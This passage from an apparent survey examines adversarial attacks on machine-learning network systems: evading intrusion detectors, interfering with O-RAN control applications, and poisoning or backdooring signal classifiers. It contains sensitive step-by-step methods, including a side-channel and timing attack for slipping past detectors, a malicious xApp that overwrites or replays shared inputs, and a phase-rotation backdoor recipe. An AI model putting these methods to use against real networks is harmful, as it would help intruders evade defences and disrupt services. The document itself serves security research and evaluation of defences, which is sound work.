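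Real changes to the traffic have side effects that may push the flow back towards a "malicious" label. The two extra packets lower the mean packet size, but they also raise the byte rate and change the gaps between packets.

How much an intruder can change their traffic depends on the attack. Someone guessing passwords can wait a minute between attempts and still succeed eventually, but a flooding attack that slows down enough to look harmless loses most of its effect.

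### Whether published attacks describe real traffic

An altered row that fools the model helps an intruder evade the detector only if some real flow can produce that row, a condition the usual argument for concern leaves out. Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, tested this condition on NSL-KDD, a benchmark whose traffic dates from 1998. They ran standard attacks and discarded every result that broke certain rules. For example, each TCP flow had to have a service and a status flag that TCP allows, and yes-or-no fields had to contain 0 or 1. Up to 80.3% of the results were invalid, depending on the attack.

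Grini and colleagues also computed attacks on one neural network and tried them on seven other models, using a measure of damage they call severity. Against a random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees, PGD's severity fell from 48% before filtering to 4.3% after. Against a convolutional network, it fell from 54% to 0.2%. The severity of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which makes smaller changes, fell only from 39% to 31% against the random forest.

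The 80.3% figure may be too low, because the filter does not check arithmetic relations such as the one between bytes, packets and mean size. But the sharp drop in severity probably overstates how safe the models are. Four different attacks ended with the same severity against the forest (4.27%), which suggests that mostly the same flows passed the filter each time, perhaps ones the attacks had barely altered. The filter also discards invalid flows only after the attack, whereas a competent attacker would search only among valid ones.

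Attacks designed to satisfy the constraints have done better. According to Kumar and colleagues, Sheatsley and colleagues took an attack that edits only a few influential features, adapted it to obey network rules, and found that the rules did not make detectors much more robust. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) describes another attack, by Debicha and colleagues, that evaded detection by changing packet counts, byte counts and durations, then projecting the result back onto the set of allowed flows. The constraints seem to be a weaker defence against attackers in general than against attacks borrowed directly from image research.

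NetDiffuser uses a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic data by removing noise in small steps. Kumar and colleagues first choose 16 to 30 features to change that are only loosely correlated with the others. They then add noise to a real flow's features until little of the original remains. As the diffusion model removes the noise, an attack such as PGD repeatedly pushes the chosen features towards a wrong label.

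The resulting rows resemble real traffic statistically but may still be impossible. For example, the smallest packet size in a flow can never exceed the mean, even if the two are only weakly correlated. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that changing the minimum can affect the mean, but consider the dependence weak enough to ignore. A more serious problem is that the diffusion model rewrites the whole row from near-random noise, so the result may no longer describe the original intrusion. The attack also requires full knowledge of the detector, and it produces only a row of features, which an attacker would still have to turn into packets.

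### Which models are easiest to fool

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared three families of models on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1.2 million flows from connected devices. The random forest was the most accurate on unaltered traffic, at 99.98%, but by far the easiest to fool. A one-step attack that moved each feature by 0.01 of its standard deviation cut its accuracy to 26.8%, about what a model would score by calling every flow harmless. Under the same attack, an LSTM scored 85.0% and the model they call a CNN scored 95.5%. Under PGD, a multi-step attack, the CNN fell to 85.4% with the same limit on changes, and all three models scored below 30% with a limit ten times larger.

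Raj and colleagues attribute the random forest's drop in performance to its sharp thresholds. A decision tree might split flows at a duration of 1.50 seconds, so a change from 1.49 to 1.51 can send a flow down a different branch. The drop is particularly striking because the attack was computed on the CNN and only transferred to the forest.

The forest's weakness may also come from the choice of features. The inputs included each flow's identifier, source port and timestamp, all converted to numbers. If the dataset's creators ran different attacks at different times, a forest could reach near-perfect accuracy by learning when each attack ran. In recordings that span several days, 0.01 of a standard deviation in the timestamp can be many minutes, enough to move a flow into the period of a different attack. Kumar and colleagues removed such fields from their data because they don't describe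 how traffic behaves. Repeating the comparison without them would show how much of the forest's weakness comes from its thresholds.

In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) tested 15 models on a much broader dataset, NF-UQ-NIDS. Eight attacks on a single neural network produced the perturbations, which transferred to the other models. On average, the share of malicious flows the models caught fell from 87% to 67%. The 67% figure covers both altered and unaltered flows, so the models caught an even smaller share of the altered ones.

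The random forest also fell sharply here, from 97% to 65%. But LightGBM, which also uses decision trees, was the best of the 15 at 87%. This makes it hard to accept Raj and colleagues' advice to choose CNNs because trees are brittle. Their CNN has no convolutions, only six fully connected layers.

Neither experiment produced packets. Alatawi describes hers as a test of feature-level robustness, and Raj and colleagues concede that their attacks would produce broken packets. The figures help compare how sensitive models are to small changes, but they don't estimate how often an intruder would evade detection.

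### What an intruder can find out

Even if an adversarial feature vector describes a real flow, the attacker has to find it. Kumar and colleagues consider full knowledge of the detector realistic, because many models are open source and an attacker can build a close imitation. Ennaji and colleagues disagree, because even companies that buy these systems often do not know how they work internally.

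The feature extractor is probably the easier part to copy, since tools such as CICFlowMeter are public and an intruder can run them on their own traffic. But an operator may change settings such as how long a flow can be idle before the extractor closes it. The intruder and the detector also measure packet times at different points on the path, and queues and retransmissions alter the gaps between packets along the way, so a perturbation that depends on a precise gap may not survive.

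Learning how the detector labelled a flow is harder. Many black-box attacks assume that the attacker can submit a flow, read the label and try again, perhaps thousands of times. But an intrusion detector sends its alerts to the operator's staff, not to the sender. If the system blocks the flows it flags, the attacker can infer the label from a broken connection. If it only raises alerts, the attacker can't tell whether a flow passed or is being investigated. Each failed attempt also gives the operator evidence of the attack.

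Ennaji and colleagues tried to do without these answers, using indirect signs of how the detector reacts. Their attack on a random forest trained on the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset works as follows:

1. Capture traffic and record packet sizes, ports and times.
2. Make small random changes and send the packets again.
3. Measure the detector's response time, processor load, memory use, dropped packets and processing delay.
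4. Find abrupt changes in these readings and test statistically which traffic features explain them.
5. Shift those features to evade the detector.

The analysis selected duration, total packets, packets per second and bytes per second. After the final step, the detector caught 44% of malicious flows instead of 97%, and its overall accuracy fell from 99.25% to 48%.

The attack needs no labels, but it needs readings of the detector's processor load and memory use, which an outsider normally cannot get. An attacker who can get them has probably already gained access to the machine or shares it with the detector.

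The last step also appears to happen in feature space, because it shifts each feature separately. A flow of 10 packets over 2 seconds has a rate of 5 packets per second. Raising all three numbers by 10% gives 11 packets, 2.2 seconds and 5.5 packets per second, but a flow of 11 packets over 2.2 seconds still has a rate of 5 packets per second.

The test seems to have altered harmless flows as well, which an intruder usually cannot do. Precision, the share of alerts that were correct, fell from 97% to 48%. If the detector had only missed more attacks, precision would still have been about 94%. The 44% figure is therefore more relevant, but it also depends on flows that may be impossible to send.

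### Moving packets across a window boundary

Some detectors for industrial networks divide time into fixed windows and compute features for each window. The model then judges the state of the monitored process from these features. In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) exploit this with their Phantom State Attack, which alters only the times at which packets are sent.

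Suppose windows last one second and an intruder's ten packets arrive one after another between 0.90 and 0.99 seconds. The first window contains a burst of ten packets and the next contains none. If the intruder delays the last five packets by 0.05 seconds, each window contains five. The same packets arrive in the same order, but the burst no longer appears in the features.

For each packet, the attack calculates the smallest timing shift that would move it across the nearest boundary. It applies the shift only if it falls within the flow's normal timing variation, and adds a little randomness so that the packets do not bunch up suspiciously. The intruder needs neither the detector's outputs nor a surrogate model. An earlier timing attack, TANTRA, also avoided queries, but had to train a neural network on harmless traffic to imitate the gaps between its packets.

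This is much closer to a problem-space attack than the others, because an intruder controls scheduling and a small delay leaves the content intact. The intruder still has to guess the length and starting point of the windows. Ennaji and colleagues (2026) argue that this is feasible because common tools use only a few default lengths. An operator could make guessing harder by choosing window boundaries at random, but a random boundary could also split a burst and make it harder to detect.

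The timing attack was tested on two industrial datasets, ToN-IoT and CIC IIoT 2025, against a neural network and two models made of decision trees, a random forest and XGBoost. Detection got worse for flows with enough packets to redistribute and hardly changed for the rest. An attack with access to the detector's outputs succeeded more often but needed many queries per window. The timing attack would do little to hide an intrusion of only a few packets, and defences against the attack would do little to help detect one.

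### Defences and the attackers they faced

The most obvious defence against impossible flows, rejecting any row whose totals and averages disagree, would stop many published attacks but almost no real intruders. Packets that cross the network always produce consistent features because the extractor computes them all from the same traffic. The check helps only if someone has tampered with the records between the extractor and the model.

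A similar problem may affect defences that learn to recognise adversarial flows. Alatawi trained a LightGBM ensemble to label flows as normal, attack or adversarial. The average share of altered attacks that passed as normal fell from 41% to 3%. However, the altered flows in the training and test sets came from the same eight attacks on the same neural network, and the attacker could not compute new perturbations against the ensemble. The ensemble may also have learned to detect unrealistic values that feature-space attacks leave behind, such as a fractional packet count, which an intruder sending real packets would not produce.

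NetDiffuser suggests how much an unchanged defence can weaken when the attack changes. Kumar and colleagues tested two detectors of adversarial inputs. Artifact flags rows that are unusual in a neural network's internal features or that make its predictions uncertain. MANDA, designed for intrusion detection, flags rows that lie close to a decision boundary or whose predicted label conflicts with that of similar traffic. They scored both on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. On the UNSW-NB15 dataset, Artifact scored 0.9985 against a one-step gradient attack and 0.50 against the NetDiffuser version of it. MANDA's score fell from 0.92 to 0.76.

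NetDiffuser was actually the weaker attack when no filter was present:

| Traffic (UNSW-NB15, small neural network) | Accuracy without MANDA | Accuracy with MANDA |
|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient attack | 16.4% | 62.2% |
| NetDiffuser version | 65.7% | 46.8% |

Without an attack, the model's accuracy was 89.1%. Kumar and colleagues report success rates up to about 30 percentage points higher than those of the ordinary attacks, but these rates count only the results after filtering. MANDA made the results worse for NetDiffuser traffic, perhaps because it removed or mislabelled too many ordinary flows. It also took 50 minutes to process 2,000 samples on a desktop computer, or 1.5 seconds per flow, which is far too slow for a busy network. NetDiffuser did not optimise its perturbations against MANDA, so an attacker who did might be more successful.

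Other defences use what an operator knows about traffic. Alatawi mentions a study by Schneider and colleagues that tested removing the features an attacker can change most easily. This limits the attacker whatever method they use, but it also lowers accuracy if those features help to identify ordinary attacks. Operators can also watch for many similar flows in quick succession, which are a sign that someone is probing the detector. That would make query-based attacks riskier but would not affect an intruder who prepares the whole attack on a surrogate model.

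Results for ensembles are mixed. Alatawi cites one study in which voting among several models was more robust than a single model, and another in which it was not. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini tested a separate anomaly detector, which caught only 16% of their altered traffic. But they had trained it on a mixture that included the altered flows, so it may have learned to treat them as normal.

### Hiding from a traffic classifier

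Traffic classifiers can also threaten the privacy of the people whose traffic they analyse. In website fingerprinting, an observer such as an internet provider tries to work out which site someone is visiting through an encrypted connection. Encryption hides the content of packets but not their sizes, directions and times, which often differ from site to site. Here the attacker runs the classifier, and the user perturbs traffic as a defence.

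The user faces much the same constraints as an intruder, and can delay packets or add dummy ones as long as the page still loads. Most of the traffic comes from the website, so effective changes usually require help from a relay along the path. The user also has to choose dummy packets before seeing the rest of the page's traffic. Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2021), in *Defeating DNN-Based Traffic Analysis Systems in Real-Time With Blind Adversarial Perturbations*, address this by computing universal perturbations in advance and applying them to live connections.

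An intruder can attack a detector that is already trained, but a user trying to hide their traffic has a harder task because the observer can train a classifier after seeing the defence. The observer can download a public privacy tool, visit thousands of sites through it and train a new classifier on the resulting traffic. A perturbation that fools today's classifier may therefore offer little protection.

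*Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam, Imani and colleagues, 2018) studied Tor, a network that hides users' locations by passing traffic through several relays. Its classifier identified more than 98% of visits to a fixed list of sites. It still identified about 90% after training on traffic protected by WTF-PAD, a defence that fills conspicuous gaps in traffic with dummy packets. Walkie-Talkie, which makes pairs of sites produce matching traffic, reduced this to 49.7%, close to what an observer would get by correctly identifying the pair and then guessing between the two sites.

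Rahman, Imani and colleagues (2020) designed *Mockingbird* to resist an observer who retrains their classifier. Ordinary gradient attacks tend to move traffic in predictable directions, which a new classifier can learn. Mockingbird instead moves each visit's traffic towards a randomly chosen example from another site. It reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on protected traffic from 98% to between 42% and 58%, but used 58% more bandwidth.

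## Attacks on the software that controls a radio network

Control applications in an O-RAN network carry out their own decisions, whereas most intrusion detectors raise an alert and leave the response to someone else. These applications move users between cells, change how a base station transmits or switch it off to save power, so an attacker who causes one of them to make a wrong decision can degrade the network without sending it any commands.

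O-RAN splits a base station into a radio unit, a distributed unit and a central unit, and puts two controllers above them. The non-real-time controller runs the rApps and sends policies to the near-real-time controller, which runs the xApps. The near-real-time controller receives measurements and sends commands over an interface called E2. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (Liang and Zhang, 2026) cites a forecast of about 1.3 million Open RAN base stations by the end of the decade, although that does not show how many will run third-party applications.

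### How one application can change another's input

The near-real-time controller keeps measurements in a database that its xApps share. An interface called the Shared Data Layer lets them read, write and modify the records. Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, built an xApp that looks for jammers in the signals arriving from phones, and timed each step:

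1. The base station sends the controller its last 10 milliseconds of I/Q samples (272 ms).
2. The controller forwards them to a separate service (133 ms), which turns them into a spectrogram and stores it in the database (97 ms).
3. The xApp reads the latest spectrogram and decides whether a jammer is present (44 ms).
4. The controller tells the base station how to respond (well under 1 ms).

The whole loop takes 546 ms. A second version of the xApp reads four performance figures, such as the block error rate, instead of a spectrogram, and takes 56 ms.

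A malicious xApp on the same controller can overwrite the spectrogram between steps 2 and 3. The jammer detector still works correctly, but its input is false. This is an evasion attack because it changes the model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged. Encrypting the E2 link would not prevent it, since the malicious xApp is already inside the controller. Encryption still helps against tampering with reports on their way to the controller. *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN* (Groen, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) found that it added no more than 50 microseconds of processing delay per packet, though it used a lot of processor time.

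An xApp with permission to send commands could do harm more directly. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) describes an attack that uses the controller to route users' traffic into a dead end. An attacker who instead corrupts another application's input needs only access to data, and the operator's logs would probably show the harmful command coming from that trusted application.

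### Access controls and their gaps

*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) summarises the controls in O-RAN's security specification. Each xApp has an identity tied to its credentials and a certificate signed by the operator. The xApp and the controller authenticate each other over an encrypted connection, and the controller checks that nobody has altered the software package. The controller also authenticates the xApp before granting it access to the Shared Data Layer. The xApp's role and attributes, such as its function, then determine what it can read or write. rApps go through a similar process.

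The operator learns from these checks who supplied an application, but little about what it will do. An attacker who compromises a vendor, or a software library that the vendor uses, can get malicious code into a correctly signed package. That code can stay dormant until the operator has finished testing. *Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for ORAN RIC Applications* (2026) lists other attack routes, such as a tampered registry that distributes an old version with known flaws.

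Misconfiguration is a simpler route, because an xApp that only needs to read measurements but whose role also lets it write them already has the access the attack requires. Gajjar and colleagues point to ordinary security failures at telecom companies, including a 4G misconfiguration at Virgin Media O2 that exposed the locations of users' devices. These failures make misconfiguration plausible, but none involved an xApp.

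Even access that the operator grants on purpose can be risky. Gajjar and colleagues describe an experiment by Ganiyu and colleagues in which an authenticated outside subscriber to the network's analytics passed them to a jammer. The jammer could then adapt to the traffic, and had nearly the same effect as constant jamming while using much less energy.

In *rApp/xApp Attestation*, Alimohammadi, Şahin and colleagues (2026) reviewed eight O-RAN security documents and found no concrete procedure for verifying that a deployed xApp or rApp is still in its approved state. They propose one in which the controller sends a challenge, a small agent in the application returns a cryptographic hash of the application's code and settings, and the controller compares the hash with an approved value. Their prototype took less than 40 ms.

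Comparing a running xApp's hash with the approved hash would catch code injected into the xApp while it runs. An xApp that was already malicious when the operator approved it would pass every time, because the approved hash was computed from the malicious code. Detecting it requires monitoring its behaviour, which Alimohammadi and colleagues leave as a possible extension.

### From full knowledge to a copied model

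The first attack on an xApp assumed full knowledge of the model. In *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023) attacked an interference classifier by changing images of the signal in a shared store. They simulated the base station and used a small web server in place of the Shared Data Layer. On their synthetic dataset, PGD reduced accuracy from 99.9% to zero when it could change each pixel by up to 4%.

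A year later, Chiejina and colleagues used real radios, again with a white-box attacker. With ε = 0.1, their attack cut accuracy from 98% to 0% for the classifier that used spectrograms, and from 97.9% to 3.7% for the version that used performance figures.

Gajjar and colleagues dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the model. Their malicious xApp observes the target model's inputs and output labels and trains several surrogate models on these pairs, using 3,000 pairs for the spectrogram classifier. The attacker then selects the surrogate that agrees with the target most often, computes a universal perturbation on it, and adds that perturbation to new spectrograms in the database.

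The table gives the target's accuracy under attack for five surrogates. Half of the spectrograms contain interference, so guessing would score 50%. The input-specific attack is the fast gradient sign method.

| Surrogate | Agreement with target | Input-specific, ε = 0.2 | Universal, ε = 0.2 | Universal, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as the target | 98.9% | 5.8% | 72.9% | 35.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 99.6% | 66.2% | 89.2% | 37.3% |
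| MobileNetV2 | 82.8% | 63.6% | 92.7% | 59.8% |
| ResNet50 | 98.8% | 50.3% | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| Single layer | 62.3% | 81.0% | 97.4% | 72.0% |

A surrogate that agrees with the target on ordinary inputs does not necessarily produce effective perturbations. ResNet50 matched 98.8% of the target's labels, but its universal perturbation was the weakest of the five at ε = 0.5. MobileNetV2 matched only 82.8%, yet its perturbation did more damage. The attacker's rule of choosing the surrogate with the highest agreement worked here because that surrogate, DenseNet121, also happened to produce an effective perturbation.

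The perturbations are also large. The pixel values appear to run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.5 lets the attacker change a pixel by half the brightness range. At ε = 0.1, the target was still 98.8% accurate under the DenseNet121 universal perturbation. Gajjar and colleagues consider their attack comparable to the white-box one, but it is comparable only if the attacker can make the larger changes.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many jammers a classifier misses, which is what matters most to an operator. If half the spectrograms contain interference, a classifier that labels them all "no interference" scores 50% and misses every jammer. Labelling them all "interference" gives the same score but misses none.

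### Why timing decides the attack on an xApp

A near-real-time control loop has to finish within a second. On MobileNetV2, the fast gradient sign method took 1.4 seconds to compute a perturbation for one spectrogram, and on DenseNet121 it took 4 seconds. Gajjar and colleagues calculate that the attacker would leave 64.5% of spectrograms unaltered with the first surrogate and 87.5% with the second. One new spectrogram every half second would give almost exactly these shares:

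1 − 0.5/1.4058 ≈ 0.644 and 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875

Even this may overstate what the attacker can do. A perturbation that takes 1.4 seconds to generate is ready only after two newer spectrograms have arrived, and the xApp has probably read the original by then.

A universal perturbation avoids the delay because the attacker prepares it in advance and then only has to add it to each new spectrogram. Gajjar and colleagues prepared theirs from 350 observed spectrograms.

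Gajjar and colleagues tested both attacks on a small LTE/5G network, with software-defined radios for the base station, the phone and a jammer. The phone's signal and the jamming were sent over the air, but the malicious xApp wrote its perturbations into the database. When the target xApp detects interference, the base station adapts its modulation and error correction to the conditions, but if the xApp misses it, the base station keeps a fixed setting, which the jammer can overwhelm. The universal perturbation caused more failed blocks and lower throughput. The input-specific attack had an uneven effect because the xApp often read a spectrogram before the attacker had altered it.

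The harm therefore requires both a malicious xApp and a nearby jammer. If nobody is jamming, a false alarm only makes the base station adapt unnecessarily.

How well timing protects an xApp depends on the attacker's hardware and surrogate model. 1.4 seconds is a long time for a one-step attack on a 128-by-128-pixel image. The 2024 white-box attacker used the target's own small network and altered spectrograms in time. In that setting, five-step PGD reduced throughput slightly less than the one-step method, and Chiejina and colleagues attribute the difference to PGD's extra computing time. A faster processor or a smaller surrogate would probably make input-specific attacks practical again.

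### Switching off cells

The second target was an rApp that saves power. In the network it controls, each wide coverage cell overlaps with two smaller capacity cells that handle busy periods. The rApp switches one or both capacity cells on or off depending on how much of each cell's radio resources are in use. Gajjar and colleagues trained and attacked the model with 40 days of data from a real city network, recorded every 15 minutes.

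With six possible outputs, the attacker benefits from choosing which wrong one to cause, so the attack used targeted universal perturbations. At ε = 0.5, the best black-box version produced the chosen output 68.8% of the time and some wrong output 90.0% of the time. With a surrogate of the same design as the target, these rates were 78.6% and 95.3%. The success rate for the chosen output fell quickly with smaller perturbations, to 20.9% at ε = 0.3.

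They then measured the consequences in an emulator with three coverage cells and six capacity cells. The attack switched off two capacity cells at a busy time, and their users moved to the coverage cell. That cell became overloaded, and throughput dropped suddenly.

Timing matters much less here because new data arrives only every 15 minutes. PGD on DenseNet121 produced the chosen output more often than the universal perturbation did, and took 29.75 minutes for 500 inputs, or about 3.6 seconds each. At that rate, one machine could prepare about 250 inputs in each 15-minute interval. Gajjar and colleagues warn that this would be too slow for thousands of cells, but an attacker could use several machines or target only the busiest cells.

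### Distillation and adversarial training

Chiejina and colleagues reported that defensive distillation, which other researchers had tried on channel estimators, almost completely solved the problem and worked better than adversarial training. With ε = 0.1, distillation restored accuracy to 96% for spectrograms and 98.3% for performance figures.

Gajjar and colleagues ranked the defences in the opposite order on the same kind of xApp. They counted an attack as successful once it reduced the target's accuracy to 50%, and measured how much each defence increased the average perturbation needed for success. Distillation increased it by only 0.05 and adversarial training by 0.16. The attack succeeded against the adversarially trained model by the time the average perturbation reached 0.35. Results for the power-saving rApp were similar, except that distillation worked better than adversarial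 training against small perturbations.

The difference in budgets explains part of the conflict, since the 2024 tests stopped at ε = 0.1. Another likely reason is gradient masking, where a model's gradients give an attacker no useful direction even though harmful perturbations exist. Distillation can mask the defended model's gradients, but an attacker who trains a surrogate on that model's labels gets ordinary gradients from the surrogate. The adversarial training also differed greatly. The 2024 training examples had a single perturbation size, 0.02, while Gajjar and colleagues used seven sizes up to 0.5 and generated their examples on the same type of surrogate as the attacker, which favours the defence.

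Neither defence stopped the attack, but an average change of 0.35 is about a third of the full brightness range. A spectrogram altered that much may no longer contain enough information for any classifier to label it correctly. Adversarial training was therefore useful if the operator can also detect very large changes.

A bigger problem is that an xApp with write access to the database can replace an input entirely instead of perturbing it. It could save a spectrogram from a quiet period and copy it over the current one whenever the jammer is on. This requires no surrogate and almost no computing time. Even a perfectly robust classifier would give the wrong answer, because the replayed spectrogram shows no interference. An rApp could likewise replay last night's traffic figures at noon to get busy cells switched off. Robust training helps only when something limits the attacker to small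 changes, so preventing unauthorised writes matters more for a shared database.

### Controllers whose actions change their later inputs

A jammer detector's mistakes affect the next control decision. Engineers design many network controllers to account for longer-term effects, and often train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. The reward might combine throughput and delay.

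Such a controller observes oₜ at time t, takes the action aₜ that its policy π selects, and so influences oₜ₊₁. An attacker who can perturb each observation solves

minimise E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ] over δ₀, δ₁, δ₂, …

where aₜ = π(oₜ + δₜ) and ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε

Here rₜ is the reward at time t, and γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. A perturbation that causes a small mistake can do more harm than one that causes the worst immediate action, if the mistake leaves the network in a bad state.

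Suppose a group of users generates 20 megabits of traffic per second, and an attack makes the scheduler serve only 10 megabits per second for one second. This leaves a queue of 10 megabits. If the scheduler can then serve these users at 25 megabits per second, the queue takes 2 seconds to clear. If the network is busy and the scheduler can serve them at only 21 megabits per second, it takes 10 seconds. An attacker who waits for a busy moment can therefore use the same perturbation to create a queue that takes five times as long to clear.

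Gajjar and colleagues summarise two 2024 studies by Ergu and colleagues of attacks on reinforcement-learning controllers that allocate radio resources. In one, false signal-strength measurements and altered channel parameters lowered users' data rates and disrupted services that need low latency. In the other, small changes to the inputs increased packet loss in a vehicle network. Both studies assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

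Groen and colleagues tested a controller that divides 50 blocks of radio resources among three services and chooses a scheduling policy for each service. Random noise in the controller's measurements changed more than 95% of its actions. They put an autoencoder in front of the controller to compress the measurements and suppress outliers. It roughly halved the average distance between intended and actual scheduling decisions, and reduced the average distance between intended and actual resource divisions by a factor of more than 13.

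These figures measure stability more than security. The noise was random, whereas an attacker would compute a perturbation to get past the autoencoder. The scheduling policies are numbered 0, 1 and 2, so the distance between them has no clear meaning. A controller that did not use its measurements would score perfectly, because the noise could not change its actions. The experiment also compared single decisions before and after the noise, so it does not show whether mistakes build up or the controller recovers from them.

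### Influence through reports and ordinary traffic

Some attackers can influence a controller without access to its software, because phones supply many of its measurements. Groen and colleagues describe a phone that reports low throughput when its throughput is high. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026) warns that an attacker could do this on a larger scale with a botnet of phones. An operator can catch some false reports by comparing them with the base station's own measurements.

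An attacker can also mislead the power-saving rApp with real traffic. If the attacker's phones download large files at night, the cell's measured load rises and the rApp keeps the cell on. The measurements are true, so signatures and checks on the database will not detect the attack. However, the attacker can change only some measurements this way, and only in some directions. Extra downloads raise a cell's load but cannot hide the load from other users, so the attacker can waste electricity much more easily than shut down a busy cell.

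The same idea applies to congestion control, in which a sender adjusts its rate according to packet delay and loss. An attacker who shares a link with the sender can fill the link's queue with short bursts of traffic. The sender measures a longer delay and slows down, although the link is free most of the time.

Video players face a similar problem when they choose the quality of each few seconds of video from recent download speeds. Consider a player on a 10 Mbit/s link that fetches 4-second pieces at a quality of 5 Mbit/s. Each piece takes 2 seconds to download, and the player then waits 2 seconds. An attacker on the same link sends 5 Mbit/s whenever the player is downloading. The player now measures a download speed of 5 Mbit/s and drops to a quality of 2.5 Mbit/s to leave a safety margin.

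At first the attacker has to transmit continuously, because a piece at the original quality takes 4 seconds to arrive. After the player lowers the quality, each piece takes 2 seconds, so the attacker needs to transmit only half the time. By transmitting an average of 2.5 Mbit/s, the attacker holds the video at 2.5 Mbit/s on a link that has room for 7.5 Mbit/s.

A hand-written rule based on recent download speeds would make the same mistake, so this weakness is not specific to machine learning. A learned controller may also react badly to burst patterns that were not in its training data. Testing both kinds of controller against the same bursts, while letting the attacker optimise the timing for each, would show how much risk the learned one adds.

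## Poisoned training data, backdoors and federated learning

Artificial traffic and false reports from phones can mislead a controller while it is running. If the operator later retrains the controller on the same records, the false data also changes what it learns, and the damage can last long after the attacker has gone.

Untargeted poisoning lowers a model's accuracy on all kinds of input. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output for inputs the attacker chooses, such as every flow from one kind of flood attack, and the attacker does not have to alter those inputs. A backdoor changes the output only when an input contains its trigger.

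Untargeted poisoning that causes only a small loss of accuracy can go unnoticed for a long time, as Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021). An operator whose model scores 80% cannot tell that it could have scored 85%. Targeted poisoning can be even harder to notice. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) describes an attacker who relabels malicious training examples as benign, so that a threat detector shared by vehicles misses incoming attacks. The detector still recognises benign traffic correctly, so false alarms do not increase.

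Attackers can also alter the features without changing the labels. *Federated Learning Under Attack* (2024) compares this method with label flipping on network traffic. With 1% feature poisoning, accuracy stayed at about 96% and the attack succeeded about 96% of the time. With 1% label flipping, accuracy fell to about 4%, which any operator would notice. The label-flipping result is odd, because mislabelling 1% of the data would not normally make a model wrong on nearly everything.

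### Ways into the training data

A monitoring station that records signals off the air also records any signals an attacker transmits. The attacker therefore controls the waveform but usually not the label, which comes from another source. The spectrum-sensing attack described earlier worked as poisoning only because the transmitter later learned which slots had really been idle.

Attackers can also falsify the measurements that clients report. In *Breaking Boundaries* (2023), clients send their traffic records to a common server, which trains one forecasting model. The attacker uses PGD to alter the historical data, with limits on each change of up to 30% of the range between the lowest and highest traffic volumes. For a cell that carries between 0 and 100 gigabytes an hour, the largest limit allows an error of 30 gigabytes in any hour, which a comparison with billing records would probably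 expose.

An attacker can also supply the dataset or the model. *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, 2019) mentions four routes: public signal databases, crowdsourced collections, infected models that engineers build on, and tampering while a manufacturer puts a classifier on a chip. A poisoned copy of a popular dataset such as RML2016.10a could reach many models at once.

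The last route is a device that takes part in the training, which federated learning makes possible.

### A phase shift as a trigger

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu planted the first backdoor in a modulation classifier. They imagined a security system that admits only signals in a permitted format, here 8PSK, and an attacker who wants to get 16-QAM signals past it. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker picks some of the 16-QAM signals in the training data.
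2. The attacker rotates each one by a fixed angle θ, which means multiplying every sample by e^(jθ).
3. The attacker changes the labels of the rotated signals to 8PSK and puts them back in the dataset.
4. The owner trains the classifier, which learns to label 16-QAM signals with this rotation as 8PSK.
5. Later, the attacker transmits a 16-QAM signal rotated by θ, and the classifier labels it 8PSK.

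The attacker needs the training data but no knowledge of the model. In simulation, 100 poisoned signals, or 10% of the total, were enough for a success rate above 90% at every signal-to-noise ratio.

The trigger has a weakness on a real link, because the channel also rotates signals. If the training signals arrived at every possible angle, the classifier could not distinguish a deliberate rotation from an accidental one. The classifier in this experiment seems to have relied on signals arriving at familiar angles. When Davaslioglu and Sagduyu tried randomly rotating the training signals as a defence, clean accuracy at 10 dB fell from 80% to 52%, and to 37% when they also rotated the signals at test time, so they rejected the defence. But a monitoring station that is not synchronised with the transmitter would receive randomly rotated signals anyway, and a classifier trained on such signals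 would probably be harder to attack.

### Less visible triggers

The 2019 attack leaves evidence in the dataset. Engineers have long used a signal's fourth-order statistics to identify its modulation format, and rotation does not change these statistics. A rotated 16-QAM signal labelled 8PSK therefore still has the statistics of 16-QAM.

Huang, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers*, removed this evidence by keeping the labels correct. Their trigger is a burst of random values that covers 40 of a signal's 128 samples, starting at a random point. The attacker wants 8PSK signals with the burst to pass as BPSK, but puts neither the burst nor any 8PSK signals into the dataset. Instead, the attacker takes a genuine BPSK signal y and finds a small perturbation p that solves

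minimise ‖F(y + p) − F(x + t)‖₂² over p, subject to |pᵢ| ≤ δ

Here x is an 8PSK signal, t is the trigger and F gives the features a trained network computes for a signal. The poisoned signal y + p looks like BPSK and has the right label, but its features resemble those of 8PSK with the trigger. Training on it teaches the classifier to associate those features with BPSK. The attacker needs the victim's network, or a close copy, to calculate F. The simulation also adds t directly to the received signal, without a channel from the attacker.

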